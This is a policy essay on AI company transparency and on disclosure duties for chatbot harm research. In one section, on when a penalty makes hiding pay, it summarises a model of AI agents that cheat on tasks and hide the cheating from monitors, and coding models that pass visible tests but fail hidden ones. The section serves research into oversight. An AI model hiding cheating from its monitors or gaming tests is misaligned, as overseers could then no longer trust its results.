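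Anthropic disclosed some failures voluntarily. Its August report revealed an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed, in the software that screens for dangerous chemical and biological requests, and the company revised an earlier risk rating as a result, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to, provided it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the company's files could check whether it is.

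### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the material could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected the evidence, and list what kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

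Anthropic's reason for redacting is partly commercial and partly about safety. The safety argument is that if fast progress is dangerous, a company shouldn't give every rival a method for speeding it up. But outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction hides such a method or an embarrassing fact.

METR's terms for the November assessment were still better than those for its October review of another part of the August report, on the danger that models would act against their developers' wishes in high-stakes settings. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and had the right to disclose that redactions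 had occurred. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

All of this depended on the company's consent. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because all four had agreed to take part. A voluntary system leaves out any company that declines, whether because it has more to hide or because it is less willing to be inspected.

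On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted METR report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

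Byrne is right to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure, because a secret that would help rivals if published doesn't help them if it stays confidential. Anthropic could answer that each extra reader makes a leak more likely and that a parliamentary committee has few people who can interpret training data. The committee could address the second objection by bringing in experts, perhaps from the government's own institute.

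Commons committees can order people to produce papers, but they have little power to punish those who refuse, especially foreign companies. In 2018 one committee obtained sealed Facebook documents only because an American businessman had brought them on a trip to London. The US Congress is better placed to compel disclosure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let lawmakers see what METR saw, as well as material METR had not thought to request.

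### The proposals in Congress

Most of the existing checks in the United States come from state law, and Congress may override some of them. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The draft would probably block SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, while laws on companion chatbots are more likely to survive.

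In return, large developers would face federal reporting duties, compulsory outside audits and civil penalties, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). California has no compulsory audits, so on this point the draft goes further than the law it would displace.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and organised labour. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House also had doubts, since it has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

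In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But he thinks the override is so sweeping that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good, so he wants Congress to fix it.

In September, senators were considering stronger rules. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). That would have reversed the usual arrangement, in which an official has to find the flaw in a report before the company has to justify anything. By the end of the month,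 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Anthropic's draft bill and the unpublished testing rules

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

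Licensing evaluators matters because AI companies choose and pay many of them. Accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with a public board, which inspects their work and can punish them. Without some equivalent, an AI company could hire a lenient evaluator and nobody would be responsible for noticing. Licensing could also do harm if the government used it to exclude critical evaluators or made it so expensive that only large consultancies could qualify.

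The court requirement protects companies from officials who block a model for political reasons. But a model's dangers may be serious without being imminent, and the government might be unable to prove its case if the company held most of the evidence.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In her December letter to Byrne's committee, White adds that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

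The executive branch already examines some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

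In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some of the tests may deserve secrecy, since a list of questions about biological weapons could help people who want to build them. That reason doesn't apply to the basic rules. Unless outsiders know which models the government examines, what would lead it to object and how a company can appeal, they can't tell a careful review from a cursory one or a legitimate objection from political pressure.

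### One national rule or several state rules

One practical argument for a national rule is that a company can't sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting policy for people who didn't elect its legislature. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that California's emergency office lacks. One incident might require reports to three states on two different deadlines, while most other states have no comparable law.

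The duplication burdens frontier developers less than it might seem, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and a company that meets their 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The complaint about conflicting rules is stronger for chatbots, because state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on them, but the House draft would leave most rules on chatbot use in place.

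The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. They have also improved on one another's laws. New York shortened California's deadline, and Illinois added audits. Neither change would have been possible if Congress had frozen state law in 2025. President Trump's administration opposes this kind of experimentation by states. A leaked draft order from November 2025 said California's SB 53 rested on "purely speculative suspicion", and the order he signed that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

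A three-year limit makes an override less dangerous, because Congress would have to renew it. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice the earlier rate. If that continued, those three years would bring as much progress as six years at the earlier rate.

Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states require more, as federal medical privacy law does. Companies would lose the uniformity they want, but they could still file one standard report everywhere and add a page for any state that asked for one. A state that distrusted the federal auditors could send its own.

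Any override that separates the development of AI from its use would also need to define the boundary between them clearly. Suppose California required companies to register experiments on teenagers, which would expose the halted study. The state would say it was regulating a chatbot that children already use, but the company could say that it runs such experiments to develop the next version. A judge would then have to decide whether the override blocked the requirement.

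## Whether the rules lead companies to study less or hide more

A register of experiments on teenagers could list only the experiments that companies choose to run. If a company must publish any finding of harm, and families and states can then use the finding in court, its managers may prefer not to do the research. They could cancel a study before it started without breaking any disclosure rule, which would leave everyone, including the company, knowing less.

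The main US law on children's privacy can discourage companies from finding out how old their users are. For services aimed at the general public, it applies only when a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Sattizahn says Meta avoided investing in accurate age data for virtual reality because it would probably have had to remove many accounts, and that a research director told him so explicitly. If he is right, the law gave Meta a reason not to learn which users were under 13.

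### The cost of looking

From the company's point of view, a study is worth running when

p × V > C + p × d × L

Here p is the chance that the study finds harm, V is what fixing the harm is worth to the company, and C is the cost of the study. d is the chance that a finding becomes public, and L is what the company then loses in damages, fines and customers.

Suppose a study like the halted one costs $2 million and has a 40% chance of finding harm. Fixing the harm is worth $50 million to the company, and publicity would cost it $200 million. With no duty to publish, managers put the chance that a leak or court order makes the finding public at 10%. The expected benefit is $20 million and the expected cost is $10 million, so they run the study. A duty to publish makes publicity certain if the study finds harm, which raises the expected cost to $82 million.

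| Situation | Result if the company studies | Result if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish, 10% chance of exposure | +$10 million | 0 | Study |
| No duty to publish, 30% chance of exposure | −$6 million | 0 | Don't study |
| Duty to publish | −$62 million | 0 | Don't study |
| Duty to publish, $1 million penalty for not studying | −$62 million | −$1 million | Don't study |
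| Duty to publish, $70 million penalty for not studying | −$62 million | −$70 million | Study |

A $1 million penalty, the maximum under SB 53, makes no difference here. The $70 million penalty works only if the regulator notices at least 89% of missing studies. If the regulator noticed half, the penalty would have to exceed $124 million to work.

The second row involves no duty, but with these numbers the company still stops studying once it puts the chance of exposure above 22.5%. This matters for the debate about new laws because leaks and lawsuits can discourage research too, without reliably giving the public any findings.

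The $200 million is the most doubtful number. Under a duty to publish, the study would still be worthwhile if publicity cost less than $45 million, and that cost depends partly on what the company does with the result. The states that sued Meta accused it of misleading the public, which is a hard accusation to make against a company that promptly publishes a finding and acts on it. But a written finding also helps plaintiffs prove that a company knew of a danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. The potential liability is large, since thousands of individual users and more than a thousand school districts are suing social media companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*.

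Companies that don't study a danger also face legal risk, since a court can find them negligent for missing a danger they should have discovered. The table sets that risk at zero, which makes the objection look stronger than it is.

### Research at Meta and its rivals after 2021

Frances Haugen's leak made exposure more likely but created no duty to publish, so Meta's response is a partial test of whether the rules lead companies to study less or hide more. Sattizahn (2025) told the Senate in his opening statement that the company introduced new controls on research and locked down the internal groups where staff had shared data. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, began arguing one to one with researchers who questioned the restrictions.

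Meta's new rules for research on "sensitive" topics covered children, gender, race and harassment, among others, according to *Former Meta researchers*, a press report that draws on documents obtained by *The Washington Post*. The rules advised researchers to "be mindful" about how they framed studies and to avoid calling anything "illegal". The Hill's *Meta back in the hot seat* reports that the whistleblowers described a "vast and negative change" after Haugen's disclosures.

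In September 2022 Meta also disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about 20 engineers, ethicists and others who assessed the possible harms of new products. According to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a spokesman said the work was "more of a priority than ever" and that most of the team would continue it elsewhere in the company. Meta laid off 11,000 people two months later, so cost-cutting may explain the decision just as well as fear of leaks.

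Meta says it has approved almost 180 virtual-reality studies since 2022, and this is its strongest reply. Outsiders have no comparable count from before the leak, so they can't tell whether research fell. A count of studies also wouldn't show which questions lawyers removed.

The evidence on Meta's rivals is thin. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern that companies may cut sensitive research or restrict access to data, but this concern is not evidence that any have done so. Soon after the leak, a commentary in ProMarket predicted that companies would avoid hiring people who might leak, although such people often bring useful dissent. There seem to be no hiring figures that could test this prediction.

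Some rivals kept studying problems on their own platforms. Less than three weeks after Haugen appeared on television, Twitter published research showing that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. The team that did the research was laid off a year later, when Elon Musk bought the company and cut about half the staff. In November 2022, Snap employees were discussing roughly 10,000 monthly reports of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), according to a complaint by New Mexico's attorney general.

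OpenAI and Anthropic also built large safety research teams after 2021, which counts against the idea that exposure always stops research. But much of their work has commercial value, since a company that learns why its model disobeys instructions can sell a better one. Studies of teenagers often lack that value, and a company that finds its chatbot keeps them awake may have to persuade them to use it less.

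### Medicine, aviation and car safety

Around 1990 New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. In 2003, however, the economist David Dranove and three colleagues compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published such figures, with patients in other states. They found that surgery had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had fared worse. Surgeons could improve their published record by avoiding difficult cases, because the adjustment left out some of what they could see about a patient's health.

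A chatbot company could do something similar by excluding teenagers with a history of depression from its studies. It might give an ethical reason, and the published result would look better.

Hospital staff leave many mistakes unreported. Hochberg cites a 2000 review that estimated that 50% to 96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported. The wide range mainly shows that researchers knew little about the true rate.

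Danish aviation provides the best evidence that protection can change this. Air traffic controllers there filed about 15 incident reports a year when a report could lead to punishment. In 2001 Denmark barred penalties against people who reported incidents, and made it an offence to fail to report one or to reveal a reporter's identity. The controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. A sixtyfold rise is hard to explain without the change in the law, though much of it probably came from minor events, and the figure doesn't measure accidents prevented.

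General Motors shows how a reporting duty can fail. American car manufacturers must tell the federal safety regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. General Motors didn't recall cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, although some of its staff had known of problems for about a decade. A 2008 internal presentation had told employees to avoid 69 words and phrases in their reports, including "defect" and "safety". The example shows why a rule should depend on facts, such as a number of injuries, that employees can't change by choosing a milder word. It doesn't show that the duty caused the evasion, because the company was already subject to the duty.

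### When a penalty makes hiding pay

Hochberg's mathematical model shows when punishment encourages concealment, but it describes AI systems in training and applies to companies only by analogy. In the model, an AI agent can cheat openly or hide its cheating, and it loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it. The agent does better by hiding when the drop in its chance of being caught, multiplied by the reward, is greater than what it gives up to hide. For example, if the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, the agent does better by hiding unless it has to give up the equivalent of more than 60% of the reward to do so.

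A company's formal study leaves a plan, a dataset and a report, which an inspector can request. An informal test leaves much less, especially if staff pass on the result by word of mouth. A fine for unpublished studies could therefore push research into forms that inspectors are unlikely to find. In Hochberg's model, a fine makes hidden cheating even more attractive compared with open cheating. In his main example, the fine had to be more than 8.7 times the reward to deter hidden cheating on impossible tasks.

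Two other responses did better in the model. One removed the reward for cheating, whether or not the monitor caught it. The other rewarded the agent for honestly reporting that it couldn't do a task, and checked a share of those reports. When Hochberg simulated a single neural network, rewarding honest reports worked much more reliably if it began before the penalty. This would suggest that lawmakers should protect honest reports first and raise fines later.

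The analogy is weak evidence on its own, because hiding a study requires many people to stay silent, and any of them may leak it. Concealment is therefore probably harder for a company than for a piece of software. Hochberg's data also don't establish that penalties increase concealment. He reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models faced penalties from a deception detector. Models that passed the test they could see but failed many hidden ones were less common where the penalty was higher.

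### A duty to measure

If a law requires a company to study a risk as well as publish the result, managers who cancel the work to avoid a bad finding face a penalty. The requirement also protects careful companies from rivals that would otherwise skip the research and advertise an apparently clean record.

*New screen time guidelines bolster case for child safety guardrails*, an article by paediatricians in Tech Policy Press, argues that looking for problems openly creates "a culture of quality rather than avoidance". It compares this to hospitals' routine efforts to find and correct their own failings. However, hospitals often protect those reviews from lawsuits, which a duty to measure does not do.

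The main drawback is that a company can comply by running a study designed to find nothing. Suppose 10% of teenagers with unlimited access to a chatbot report thoughts of self-harm, against 8% of those with a time limit. An experiment would need about 3,200 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 200 in each group, the chance would be about 10%. If the experiment missed the difference, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant effect.

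A regulator could prevent this by setting the minimum number of participants, the questions and the length of the trial. But fixed requirements go out of date, and officials who choose the questions may overlook a new harm. They would also have to exempt small companies, which don't have 6,400 teenage users to study, so officials would learn little about a small service that was especially dangerous.

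### Confidential reports with limited immunity

Legal protection makes a finding less expensive for the company. In the invented example, the company would study the risk despite a duty to report if protection cut the expected cost of exposure from $200 million to less than $45 million. Keeping the report confidential would reduce the harm to the company's reputation, and barring use of the report in lawsuits would reduce damages. Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill would partly bar such use.

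Denmark's results support this approach, but its law protected individual controllers, who had little to gain from an unsafe flight. A chatbot company can earn money from the feature that causes the harm. With full immunity, it could file a study showing the harm with the regulator, leave the product unchanged and tell a bereaved family that the study was inadmissible in court.

American hospitals have such a protection under a 2005 federal law, which keeps certain safety reports out of court so that hospitals can learn from mistakes. But Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical errors, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold those records.

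A narrower immunity would cover the report but leave the underlying data open to discovery. It could also lapse if the company failed to act within, say, 90 days, or if it had told the public the opposite of what it found. Each limit protects families but raises the expected cost of running the study. Lawmakers can't balance these effects accurately without knowing how much of companies' reluctance comes from fear of lawsuits and how much from fear of losing users, which immunity doesn't address.

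Confidentiality also leaves parents uninformed. A deadline for publishing the result would fix that, but it would bring back part of the drawback that confidentiality removed.

### Measurement by outsiders

A company gains less from not studying a risk if outside researchers might find the harm themselves. Suppose they had an 80% chance of exposing any harm the company chose not to look for, and exposure cost the company the same $200 million. Not looking would then cost the company $64 million on average, slightly more than the $62 million it would lose by studying the risk and publishing.

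Jonathan Haidt and Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher, disagree about how much damage social media does, and Hancock thinks it also brings some benefits. But in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026), they agree that the public needs independent data on each platform. The paper proposes a regular survey that builds on BEEF, Meta's own survey of bad experiences.

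The first results appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in September 2026. They were based on a survey of 472 Americans aged 13 to 17, who reported their use of 20 platforms, including email and text messaging, and their bad experiences on each. Medzerian (2026) reports in *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* that unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more violent or disturbing images, unwanted sexual images and posts that made teenagers feel worse about themselves, while TikTok disrupted sleep the most.

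*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) appears to be an earlier version of the paper and gives more detail. It describes a nationally representative survey of 482 participants that ran from February to December 2025 and asked about the previous four weeks. Among TikTok users, 42.8% said it had disrupted their sleep, compared with 28.3% of Instagram users, 11.3% of people who sent text messages and 0.6% of email users. Girls were more likely than boys to feel worse about themselves because of what others posted or sent (29.1% compared with 15.5%).

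The survey also asked about life offline, allowing a comparison that many studies of social media lack. In the earlier version, 13.5% of teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online and 2.0% had seen them offline. For content encouraging self-harm, the figures were 9.6% and 5.1%. By contrast, *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram and TikTok* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar rates of bullying online and in person, and more teenagers had experienced it in person than on any single platform.

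These figures let parents compare platforms, but they don't establish how much harm each one causes. Teenagers who already sleep badly may open TikTok at two in the morning, and an app they use for three hours has more opportunity to keep them awake than one they use for ten minutes. The sample is also small; BEEF questioned about 500 times as many people. If 300 of the participants used Instagram, its 28.3% would be uncertain by at least five percentage points in either direction, and the result for a platform with only 30 users in the sample would be almost useless.

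One of the researchers, Ravi Iyer, testified as an expert witness in the recent trial against Meta, and Haidt campaigns for age limits on social media. Hancock's involvement is some reassurance, as are the standard questions, which other researchers can repeat. Pew Research Center (2026) has separately compared teenagers' experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, so the comparison needn't depend on one team.

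Haidt and colleagues hope that published comparisons will do for social media what crash data did for cars. They write that carmakers in the 1950s feared seat belts would make their cars seem dangerous, and that it took systematic research on collisions to show that a car's design caused some injuries. Safety ratings later gave manufacturers a reason to compete on safety.

Manufacturers also designed cars to do well on the specific tests used to rate them. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, examined seven small SUVs that had earned top marks in a crash test of the front corner on the driver's side. Only one did as well when the institute tested the passenger's side. A platform could likewise reduce the harms covered by the questionnaire and neglect the rest, so researchers would have to change some questions from year to year, which would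 make trends harder to follow.

Compulsory audits would let outsiders learn more than they can from a survey. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Roadmap Holding Social Media Platforms Accountable* (2024) offers states a model law that requires independent audits. Auditors with access to internal data could match teenagers' survey answers to what those teenagers had seen, as Meta's researchers have done. But the auditors would need to follow strict privacy rules and be independent of the company.

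Neither a survey nor an audit could replace the halted study, because only the company can impose a time limit on a randomly chosen half of its users.
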